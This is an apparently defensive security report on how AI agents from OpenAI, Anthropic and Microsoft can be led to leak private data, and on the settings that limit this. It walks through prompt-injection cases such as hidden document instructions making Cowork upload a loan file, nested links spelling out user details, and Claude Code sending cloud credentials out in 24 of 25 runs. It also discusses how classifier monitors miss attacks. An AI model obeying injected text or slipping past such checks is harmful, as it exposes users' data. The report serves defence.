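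By default, write actions are set to "Always ask", so a person has to approve each one during a run. The builder can change this to "Never ask" where the app allows it, or choose a setting for particular actions. An administrator's approval settings for apps don't prevent this, because OpenAI applies them only to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. An agent in the workspace may therefore send email without asking, even if an administrator has set ChatGPT to always ask first.

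The administrator can remove the action altogether or limit its parameters, which are details such as the recipient of an email. In OpenAI's examples, an agent can send email only to addresses at the company's own domain, or read only one particular Google Doc. Administrators can set such limits for the whole workspace, and builders can set them for one agent, where OpenAI calls them action constraints.

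Builders write a constraint in ordinary language, and ChatGPT turns it into a rule for them to review. Drafting the rule relies on the model's judgement, but the builder has a chance to catch mistakes. A limit on recipients set this way gives much firmer protection than an instruction in the agent's prompt.

Constraints check the agent's requests to an app but don't filter what the app returns. OpenAI gives the example of a builder who forbids an agent to search email for the word "confidential". A search for something else can still return a confidential message. A constraint on search terms is therefore a poor way to protect private data. Limiting the account's access in the source system works better, because the app can't return messages that the account can't read.

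Administrators can use OpenAI's compliance interface to see the full configuration of every agent and a trace of every run. Nearly all log entries arrive within 30 minutes. These records help an organisation investigate a leak or find an agent whose builder has turned off approvals, but they will usually arrive too late to stop a leak.

### Shared connections in Slack

A builder chooses whose account an agent uses for each app. With an end-user account, each person who runs the agent signs in as themselves. With an agent-owned account, everyone who runs the agent uses the same connection.

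In Slack, every app has to use a shared connection. OpenAI says this is because Slack can't pause a run so that the person asking can sign in.

This changes whose private data is at risk. Suppose an employee asks an agent to search the company's files. In ChatGPT with end-user accounts, the agent can open only the files that employee can open. In Slack, it can open any file the shared account can open, which may include files the employee has never had permission to see. An attacker whose text reaches the agent there has the shared account's access, whatever the employee's own permissions.

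The worst case is a builder who connects a personal account. Anyone in the channel could then get the agent to look through the builder's mail or act in the builder's name. OpenAI warns against this and recommends a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, with access only to what the job requires. A shared connection through a service account that can read only one folder could expose less than the login of a manager who can read everything. But the builder has to set this up, and a personal account is quicker to connect.

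OpenAI also recommends using only trusted channels that contain company employees. The builder can have the agent respond to every message in a channel or only when someone mentions it, and the first setting lets more people's text reach the agent directly. Administrators can prevent all of this by withholding permission to use the Slack app or to publish agents with shared connections.

### Codex network settings

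Codex has a cloud version and a local version. The cloud version works on a copy of a company's code on OpenAI's servers, and the local version runs on the developer's computer. Both restrict network access by default with a fixed rule.

In the cloud version, the block applies while the agent is working. OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese edition of its page on internet access, explains that a setup script runs first, with internet access, to install the software a project needs. In June 2025, Willison thought this off-by-default approach sensible and noted the list of permitted domains for people who turn access on.

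In an Enterprise workspace, an administrator and a user must both act before a cloud agent can go online. OpenAI's *Admin Setup* describes a switch that administrators use to let users enable internet access. A user then has to turn it on for a particular environment, the saved configuration in which Codex works on a project. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says the user can start from an empty list of domains, a preset list called "Common dependencies", or no restriction on domains.

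The preset contains about 70 domains that programmers often download software from. Some of them, such as github.com, also host text and code from anyone who opens an account. The preset therefore limits where data can go but still lets in a lot of untrusted content.

The user can also restrict Codex's web requests to GET, which asks for a page, and two similar methods, HEAD and OPTIONS. That prevents uploads and form submissions, which use methods such as POST, but a GET request can still carry stolen data in its address. The restriction is therefore useful mainly in combination with the domain list. A read-only request to GitHub is a poor way to steal data because an outsider can't normally see which addresses GitHub's servers receive. With no restriction on domains, the same request could go to the attacker's own server.

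OpenAI says the local version's default sandbox keeps network access off unless the developer enables it in a configuration file. A developer who enables access can also turn on a proxy that allows or denies listed domains. The proxy has a "limited" mode that permits only the same three methods, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026). In that mode it refuses SOCKS5, a general-purpose type of connection, because it can't inspect the encrypted traffic to check that a request only reads.

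A single developer can open the local version to the network unless the organisation prevents it. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Security* (2026) describes a requirements file that lets administrators enforce network rules on developers' machines.

Codex can also reach the web through a browser in the desktop app or through Chrome, and separate controls cover this access. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, an administrator can block all websites except approved ones, and control uploads and downloads site by site. Members can't override these rules by approving a request. Codex checks the policies from top to bottom, and a policy marked "Stops after match" makes it skip all the policies below, including the workspace's general restrictions, so an exception meant for one team could remove more protection than the administrator intended.

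Connected apps have a weaker rule. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks before using a tool marked as destructive and can ask about tools marked as having other side effects. But the tool's author supplies those markings, so the check depends on their being honest and correct.

Lockdown Mode doesn't change Codex's network access, so an employee in a Lockdown Mode role may be limited to cached pages in ChatGPT but have unrestricted internet access in a Codex environment. The administrator has to restrict Codex's access separately, with the Codex internet switch for the cloud version and enforced requirements for the local one.

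### One customer email in all three products

Suppose a company has an agent that reads email from customers and can open web pages. An attacker posing as a customer sends an email with injected instructions to gather other customers' details from the mailbox and open a page on the attacker's site with those details in the address. The mailbox supplies both the private data and the hostile text. Disconnecting it would stop the theft, but the agent needs it to do its job, so the practical remedy is to restrict the agent's web access.

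In Work Cloud, the user's browser setting may be enough to stop the attack. Under "Always ask", the user sees a request to visit an unfamiliar website and can refuse. If a program in the container makes the request instead, the domain list applies, and Willison's tests suggest that this list is unrestricted by default. Limiting it to the company's own services would block the attacker's site. In a managed workspace, the documented way for an administrator to guarantee that the attack fails is to turn off Work Cloud for the support team.

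Whether a workspace agent can open a web page depends on the tools its builder gives it. The default approval for write actions may not apply, because opening a page is a read action. The builder can leave out web search, which is optional, and any custom connector that fetches pages. ChatGPT's known-address rule might also block the request if it covers workspace agents, but OpenAI's security overview does not mention it.

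The agent could still email the data to the attacker. With "Always ask", a colleague could stop the email, provided that the builder has kept the setting and the colleague reads the draft. A rule limiting recipients to the company's domain would block the email, but it would also block a support agent's replies to customers. The builder of a support agent therefore has to either rely on a colleague to catch the email or have the agent send replies only to colleagues, who would then forward them to customers.

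If a developer connects the support mailbox to Codex, the default network rule stops any command from contacting the attacker's site. In the cloud version, the administrator can keep this block in place for everyone by leaving internet access off. If access is on, protection depends on the domain list a user chose for the environment. On a developer's own computer, protection depends on the configuration file, unless an administrator has enforced the setting. If Codex opens the attacker's page in a browser instead of running a command, the administrator's list of approved websites would have to block it.

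## Claude chat and Claude Cowork: rules on which addresses the agent may open

In ordinary chat and in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, Claude by default opens a web address only if the user entered it or a web search returned it. OpenAI uses a different test for ChatGPT, which automatically opens an address if an independent crawler has already found it on the public web.

The rule covers only the tool that fetches web pages. Claude can also reach the internet through programs it writes, through connectors and through a browser, and Anthropic restricts each of these with separate settings.

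### How the web fetch rule works

Claude chat can meet all three conditions for data theft. Willison (2026) points out that its memories of past conversations are private data, and that its web fetch tool can both bring in hostile instructions and send data out in the addresses it requests.

When Claude tries to open a web page, software outside the model compares the address with those the user has entered or the search tool has returned. If it matches one, the software fetches the page and adds its text to the conversation. Otherwise, the software blocks the attempt before any request reaches the website.

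Limiting Claude to permitted addresses stops the most common form of data theft, in which the agent sends out private data inside a web address. The attacker can choose the start of that address in advance but doesn't yet have the data that completes it. Only the model can add that data, so the finished address won't be among the permitted ones. When Willison tested the consumer version in September 2025, Claude could not open addresses it had put together itself.

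The protection depends on keeping attackers from adding addresses to the permitted set. In July 2026 it emerged that they could.

### The July 2026 gap

Ayush Paul found that Claude could also open links contained in pages it had already fetched, which let whoever wrote a page decide which addresses Claude could open next. Paul built a site of nested links and got Claude to spell out information it had about the user by choosing which links to follow. The rule permitted every request because Claude composed none of the addresses.

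A choice among N links carries at most log2 N bits, as with ChatGPT's rule, but Paul's site could offer new links at every step. The test extracted the user's name, home city and employer, which are short enough to spell out this way and together could identify many people. A long document would have taken far more requests.

Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool open links it finds in fetched pages, a fix also reported in Hackaday's *This Week In Security*. Anthropic did not pay Paul a bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally. If so, the company knew about the leak but had not yet closed it when Paul demonstrated it.

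The fix makes Claude somewhat less convenient to use. If a user asks Claude to read a report linked from a company's news page, Claude may have to find the report through a search, or the user may have to paste the link. Claude can still reveal a little information through which search results it opens, but an attacker would first have to get enough pages into those results.

### The same tool in developers' applications

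Other companies can add web fetch to their own software through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets programs send requests to Claude. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of its documentation, lists three sources of permitted addresses:

- messages from the user;
- results from client tools, which the developer's own software runs;
- results from earlier web searches and fetches.

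By default, the API still lets Claude open links it finds in fetched pages, which Anthropic no longer allows in Claude chat. The API blocks addresses that appear only in Claude's output or in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model.

In an API request, a "user message" contains whatever the developer's program puts there, and a person may not have typed any of it. Many applications insert untrusted text into these messages, a problem Willison saw when the tool appeared in September 2025. If a company's program pastes each customer email into a user message and asks Claude for a summary, every link in the email counts as permitted, even though a stranger wrote it.

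One such link can't contain the company's data, since the attacker wrote it before the data was available. But if it leads to a site full of links, Claude could leak information by choosing among them, as in Paul's test. A person who pastes a stranger's email into Claude chat also adds its links to the permitted set, but there Claude can no longer follow links on the pages it opens.

Client tools create a larger gap in the rule because they may return text that Claude wrote. Anthropic gives the example of a tool that runs Claude's code and returns whatever the code prints. If the output includes an address Claude composed, Claude is then allowed to open it. That address could contain private data in full, which defeats the purpose of the rule.

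Developers can close these routes with the `url_sources` setting. They can turn off any of the three sources, or accept tool results only from tools they name. They can also accept results from every tool except those they name, but this is less safe because any tool they add later will automatically count as a permitted source.

The web fetch tool also rejects addresses that are longer than 250 characters or appear to include a password or an access key, unless the same credential appears in the system prompt or the text of a user message. The credential check probably wouldn't catch a customer's name or diagnosis. Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of fetches. Developers can add one, except in Managed Agents, a version of the service in which web fetch is on by default.

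A domain allowlist gives stronger protection. The developer lists the domains that the tool may contact, and the tool refuses all others, regardless of where an address came from. According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, each entry also covers the domain's subdomains, and a developer can narrow an entry to one section of a site. Developers can use a blocklist instead, but not both in the same request. Anthropic warns that an attacker's domain can resemble a familiar name because some foreign letters look identical to English ones. Such a domain would get past a blocklist that names only the genuine site, but an allowlist would stop it unless the developer had added it by mistake.

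Willison considers the allowlist much stronger than the default rule, as long as none of the listed domains can be used to send data to an attacker. He adds that this is hard to ensure.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* (English documentation, mid-2026) warns that using the tool where Claude handles both untrusted input and sensitive data creates a risk of data theft. It tells developers to use web fetch only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. In effect, Anthropic asks them to remove either the untrusted input or the sensitive data, because its own rule only narrows the route by which web fetch could send data out. For developers worried about theft, it suggests turning the tool off, limiting the number of fetches or restricting the domains, but only the first closes that route completely.

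### The container's approved domains

Claude chat can also write and run programs, for instance to build a spreadsheet. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, these programs run in a container on the company's servers, with files that last only for the session. The programs can connect only to domains on an approved list.

Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* lists 16 domains, far fewer than Codex's preset list does. The 16 include GitHub, several services for downloading software packages, and two of Anthropic's own domains.

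Even a short list of allowed addresses can include one that an attacker could use to steal data. Anthropic's list includes npm, a JavaScript package service. PromptArmor, a company that researches security threats to AI products, discusses npm in *What domains should I add to my allowlist*. Anyone with a free account can publish a package there, so injected instructions might get an agent to publish private data in one.

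On individual plans, including free ones, network access is on by default and limited to approved sources. It is off by default on Enterprise plans. For Team plans, Anthropic's help page contradicts itself. One passage gives the default as no network access, and another gives it as access to package services only. Team owners should therefore check the setting themselves. Owners on both plans can choose among four levels:

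1. no network access;
2. package services only;
3. package services and domains that the owner adds;
4. all domains except those on Anthropic's legal blocklist.

With network access on, a program in the container could send data to an outside server. Anthropic says that turning network access off "eliminates this risk entirely", though it notes on the same page that connectors can still communicate. When network access is on, Anthropic adds a classifier that tries to detect injected instructions and stop the program. It also advises users to watch Claude's work and stop Claude if it uses data unexpectedly. Both safeguards depend on detecting the attack.

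### How files left Cowork through a permitted domain

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. It can read and edit files in a folder that the user shares with it. The original version ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the agent from the rest of the user's real one. A default list blocked most domains but allowed `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork needs Anthropic's API to function.

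Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that attackers could use this exception to steal files. Anthropic's API lets customers upload files to their own accounts. Cowork's rule checked that a request was going to Anthropic, but not whose account would receive the data. In the test, instructions hidden in a document led Claude to upload a loan estimate to the researchers' account. The file contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers, and Cowork never asked the user for approval.

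The main test used Claude Haiku. In a separate test that leaked customer records, PromptArmor also succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, which it describes as more resistant to injection.

According to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Claude chat before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic therefore released Cowork, which has access to people's own folders, with a known method of extracting data still unfixed. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine. Hackread's *Study* reported that Oasis Security also used the file-upload feature to get data out of Claude chat's sandbox.

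Anthropic described its fix in May 2026. A proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes on only those that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects any request that uses an attacker's access key. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

The company used to treat an allowlist entry as permission to contact a destination, but now suggests treating it as permission to use every function available there. Allowing GitHub, for example, means allowing an agent to post as well as download, unless another rule prevents it.

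Anthropic describes this repair only for Cowork's virtual machine. Its list for the chat container still includes `api.anthropic.com`, and the company doesn't say whether a similar check protects the container. An organisation that needs certainty can turn off the container's network access.

The repair would have been necessary even with better training. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but 5–6% of attacks succeeded when they could adapt over 100 attempts. That is somewhat lower than the 10% that independent attempts would produce, but still too high if training is the only safeguard against a persistent attacker. Anthropic concludes that developers should contain the agent first and then try to steer the model.

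### What administrators can change in Cowork

Cowork can now run on the user's computer or on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that in the cloud version, all traffic from the sandbox passes through a proxy outside it, which the agent's programs can't change or avoid. The sandbox never holds connector credentials, so an injected instruction can't make a program steal them from there.

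Cowork is on by default for Team and Enterprise plans, except in organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

| Setting | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Network access for programs | Anthropic's help page gives conflicting defaults | Off |
| Cowork sessions in the cloud | On | Off |
| Built-in browser | On | On |
| Claude in Chrome, which uses the employee's own browser | On | On, unless the organisation has disabled it |
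| Importing cookies into the built-in browser | On | On |
| Permanent approval for connectors' write actions | Off | Off |

**Network access.** Cowork follows the same network setting as Claude chat's container, so an owner can keep Cowork's programs offline or limit them to chosen domains. A change applies only to new sessions. The setting does not cover web search, web fetch or connectors, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*.

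Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about whether the organisation's network setting governs web fetches. In the architecture overview, the company says it does in local sessions. PromptArmor's *Implement Claude Cowork Securely* records a change on 29 May 2026 that let administrators control which sites Cowork may fetch when it processes search results. An administrator who relies on the domain list should therefore test whether Cowork can fetch a page from a site that isn't on it. Owners can also turn off web search for chat and Cowork.

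By default, employees can't permanently allow a connector to take write actions. They have to approve write tools again for each task, and on Enterprise plans a role with wider permissions can't override this. Cowork exempts a tool only if the connector marks it as read-only. Anthropic says most custom connectors don't mark their tools, so Cowork asks for approval for all of those connectors' tools. Asking is safer than assuming an unmarked tool is harmless, although a connector could still mark a tool wrongly. Employees can also choose a mode that approves actions automatically, unless an owner disables it.

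Administrators can also restrict connector actions, such as write access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork expands to all paid plans on macOS and Windows*. On computers the organisation manages, they can disable local MCP servers, which are connectors that run on the employee's machine and use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard.

The built-in browser is separate from the employee's usual one and starts without the employee's logins. If the employee imports cookies, websites may open already signed in, which gives Claude access to more private data. Claude in Chrome has this access from the start because it works in the browser where the employee is already signed in.

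Anthropic says both browsers block some high-risk sites, ask for permission before Claude acts on a new site, and run a safety check on every action. It doesn't specify whether the permission request appears before the page loads, when refusing it could still stop data from leaving in the address. Owners can set one list of allowed or blocked sites for both browsers. They can also turn off cookie imports or either browser.

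On an Enterprise plan, Cowork's programs start with no internet access, but a browser is available. These defaults are nearly the reverse of those in ChatGPT's Work Cloud, where Willison found that programs could apparently contact any site. For example, a law firm might use Cowork to summarise confidential files together with documents from the opposing side. If one of those documents contains injected instructions, the network setting stops a program from sending the files out, but Claude might still send them through a browser or a connector.

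To remove those routes, the firm would have to turn off both browsers and web search, and disable any connector that could pass data to an outsider. These controls are spread over several pages of the organisation's settings, and the firm would have to disable local MCP servers through its device-management software.

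## Claude Code: a model that reviews actions, and an optional sandbox

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually meets all three conditions for data theft. It runs on a developer's computer, where it can read source code and often passwords and access keys. It takes in web pages, strangers' code and the output of other programs, and its commands can contact any server. Since August 2026, the main default safeguard has been auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Claude Code also includes a sandbox that limits file and network access by fixed rule, but it is off by default.

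Auto mode is the strongest argument a vendor has made for leaving all three conditions in place. A coding agent needs access to the code, and it is much less useful if it can't install packages or read documentation online. Developers tend to switch off a rule that keeps interrupting them. A fixed list of sites also can't distinguish a routine upload to GitHub from a leak to GitHub, but a model that has read the user's request might.

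### Why Anthropic moved away from approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. A developer might face dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day, and people who see that many stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do object when they read what they are approving.

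Many users had also weakened the check themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some commands in advance. Many of those rules covered every command, or every program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off.

For many developers, then, the realistic alternative to auto mode is hardly any review. But Anthropic concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action by hand.

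### How auto mode decides

Claude Code first applies any rules the user or the organisation has written. A deny rule blocks a matching action in every mode. Claude can then read files, and edit most files in the project folder, without review. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier. In auto mode, Anthropic suspends the broadest advance approvals, because they would let commands skip the review.

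The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's requests to use tools, and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. Software first removes Claude's own explanations and whatever the tools returned, so text from a hostile web page does not reach the classifier directly, though it may still mislead the agent. The removal is deterministic, but the classifier's decision is a model's judgement. Anthropic documents the removal for requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier, but in many sessions the company's servers now do the reviewing instead.

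A separate detector scans the text that tools return. If something looks like an injected instruction, the detector adds a warning before Claude reads the text.

In the March design, the classifier worked in two stages. A quick first check, tuned to block uncertain cases, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. A slower second check then reviewed the actions the first had stopped. This cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but roughly tripled the share of missed attempts, to 5.7%, which Anthropic accepted in return for far fewer interruptions.

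By November 2026 the default instructions listed more than 40 kinds of action to block, such as sending sensitive data to outside servers or downloading and running code. Anthropic classes data theft as something the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, but the classifier is a model and still has to detect the theft. Because the defaults allow read-only web requests, it also has to detect private data in web addresses.

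After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which limits how often an attacker can try. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. The March design ended such a run when it reached either limit, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude now keeps working.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By November it was the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. People who had already chosen another mode kept it. In late October Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team.

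### The comparison with human reviewers

Anthropic based the change partly on a study of how well people review commands. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

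The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that it allowed, so 110 commands got past both. Keeping these testers as a second check behind auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had little reason to be careful, since the code wasn't theirs and nothing they cared about could break. A developer reviewing a command for their own production database would probably do better than 13.6%. But low stakes don't explain why the testers got worse during a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

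The study is good evidence that auto mode outperforms tired reviewers. It is weaker evidence that auto mode prevents theft by an attacker, because the commands in the study were obviously dangerous and an attacker would try to make theirs look routine.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

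### What zero successes in 720 attempts can support

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run a prompt injection test. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. In each scenario, the agent read content containing hostile instructions while working. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to an irreversible action that could hurt the user, such as sending out sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

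| Agent | Permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Permission prompts and safety checks off | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

The results imply 720 attempts for each model, not 720 in total. One success in 720 would be 0.14%, so an average of 0.09% requires more attempts. The 0.09% average matches two successes in 2,160 attempts, or 720 for each of three models. The Codex results match 42 and 137 successes out of 720.

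Claude's resistance in this test came almost entirely from the models themselves, which left only about two successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be a one in four chance that both successes fell in the runs without it. The test is therefore very weak evidence about the reviewing step, though it is strong evidence about the models. The effect is clearer in Codex, where Auto-review mode cut successful attacks by more than two thirds, though 42 still got through. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, and that version could perform differently.

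A result of zero also leaves room for a real risk. Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

- With *n* = 720, *p* is about 0.4%.
- With *n* = 72, *p* is about 4%.

The first figure treats all 720 attempts on one model as independent. But ten runs of one scenario are close to repetitions, because a trick that fails once on a model will usually fail on it again. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the second figure is right, and up to about 4% of similar scenarios could work. Combining the results for the three models doesn't help much, since all three were tested on the same 72 scenarios. The true bound probably lies between the two figures.

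Even at the lower figure, 0.4% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time. A 99% filter is inadequate for the same reason. The 0.4% is the highest rate consistent with the data, and the actual rate may be far lower.

Neither bound covers an attacker who adapts. Trajectory Labs used attacks that had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against the newer models or auto mode. Both agents also used the same purpose-built browser connection, so the test left out the safeguards in the vendors' own browser extensions.

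The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in a general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It also reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, but only with auto mode on.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. For data theft, the 7% figure is a rough guide to how often the classifier would fail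 once an attacker controlled the agent. Anthropic cautions that it is not the miss rate on ordinary traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to be malicious.

### Harmful code behind an ordinary command

Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison in July 2026 that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. He also pointed out that auto mode had let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with human testers.

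Willison's main objection concerned malicious software packages. A project's instructions might tell developers to run a helper program before the tests, and that program could collect private data and send it away. The command would look like normal setup, because many genuine projects include such a step, and the theft would happen inside the program. He wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could protect against that.

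Under Anthropic's default rules, the classifier should allow packages that the project already declares and block other downloaded code. This would catch an unexpected helper in a trustworthy project, but it helps much less if the project itself is hostile.

Later in August, Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent ran a command that looked harmless, and files it had downloaded caused that command to run the attacker's code. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

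Rehberger concluded that unattended coding agents should run in a container, a virtual machine or an operating-system sandbox, with restricted network access and monitoring. He also advised blocking the agent's access to home folders and credentials. Willison agreed that a sandbox was the only safe option where an attacker might target the agent.

Willison added a correction on 30 August, after a reader noted that the model had never followed hostile instructions. The attack worked through the files surrounding an innocent command. It therefore doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, which measured resistance to injected instructions. The attack does show a drawback of removing tool results from the classifier's input. Removing them keeps hostile text away from the classifier, but can also hide evidence of what a downloaded file will do.

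Anthropic updated its announcement in October but did not address Rehberger's attack. In the original version, it had already said that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

An exercise inside Anthropic supports Rehberger's advice. In February 2026 a researcher there tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but told it to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise took place before Anthropic described auto mode, so it doesn't show what the current classifier would do. But the instruction came from the user, so defences that check actions against the user's wishes have little basis for blocking it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's network and file access would be effective.

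### What the sandbox limits

Claude Code's sandbox applies such limits to the shell commands that Claude runs and to every program those commands start. The operating system enforces the limits, so a malicious package can't escape them even if an ordinary command starts it. The sandbox works on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (the Linux environment within Windows), but not directly on Windows.

The sandbox also partly addresses the complaint about interruptions, because commands inside it can run without approval. Anthropic saw 84% fewer permission prompts as a result. The company objects to relying on the sandbox because someone has to configure each new capability that needs access to the network or another part of the computer.

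By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless someone blocks access to those files. The default sandbox therefore does little to protect private data from being read and mainly restricts what can leave the computer.

The list of permitted domains starts empty. When a command needs a new domain, the user normally gets a prompt. In auto mode, Claude lists the domains that a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. Approval covers that command only. So if a developer turns on both features and changes nothing else, a model decides which sites are reachable. The `strictAllowlist` setting restores the fixed rule by refusing every unlisted domain, with no user prompt or classifier review.

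A second exception to close is that Claude may rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. In auto mode, the classifier allows or blocks the retry.

The sandbox also doesn't cover Claude's built-in tools for opening files and fetching web pages, or MCP servers on the developer's machine. Anthropic says the sandbox's domain list doesn't limit page fetches. To put everything inside one boundary, a developer has to run Claude Code itself in a container, a virtual machine or the separate sandbox software that Anthropic publishes.

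### Settings an organisation can enforce

Administrators can require the sandbox through managed settings, which the organisation distributes to developers' machines or accounts. If managed settings include one of the on-or-off options below, that value overrides the developer's own.

| Managed setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `enabled`: true | Turns the sandbox on |
| `failIfUnavailable`: true | Stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't run; otherwise commands run without it |
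| `allowUnsandboxedCommands`: false | Stops Claude from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox |
| `allowManagedDomainsOnly`: true | Refuses sandboxed commands access to any domain the administrator has not approved |
| `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`: true | Prevents developers from adding their own exceptions to blocked folders |
| `disableAutoMode`: "disable" | Removes auto mode |

The first three settings make up Anthropic's basic configuration for requiring the sandbox. They don't fix the list of domains, so a developer or the classifier can still approve new ones. An organisation that wants a deterministic limit on the data that commands can send out also needs the fourth setting.

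Administrators can also block named credential files, and developers can't remove those blocks. Administrators can list the repositories, storage and domains the organisation trusts, but that list only informs the classifier's decisions. Deny rules apply before the classifier runs and don't depend on it.

Developers can use their personal settings to list commands that run outside the sandbox, and no managed setting locks that list. Once an administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code ignores such entries in a project's own files, so a hostile project can't exempt its own commands.

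Data can also leave through a permitted domain, as it did in Cowork. By default, the sandbox's proxy checks the name of the site a program requests but does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that a program could disguise its real destination. An organisation can replace the proxy with one that inspects the traffic.

If an administrator has enforced the sandbox and the domain list, Willison's malicious package could still read the project's code but could send it only to a permitted domain. A company that installs packages from an internal copy of the public package services can leave those services off the list, along with any site where a stranger can open an account. The company would also need a deny rule for Claude's page-fetching tool, which the list doesn't cover.

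## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Cowork

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software, by design meets two of the three conditions for data theft. It can read whatever the employee using it may read, and anyone who knows the employee's address can send an email for it to find. Microsoft therefore depends on stopping data from leaving, mainly with fixed rules that apply to every customer. Since January 2025, researchers have found a way past each of the main rules.

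Copilot Cowork, an agent in the same suite, has the same access to data and can also act on it, for instance by sending email. It is a separate product from Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

### How an unread email reaches the model

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches for relevant material in their mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files and Teams chats, and in the company's SharePoint sites (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). It adds what it finds to the text the model reads and then writes an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

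Even an unopened email can enter the model's input. If an employee asks about a supplier's contract, Copilot may retrieve both the contract and a stranger's email that mentions it, and the model processes them as one sequence.

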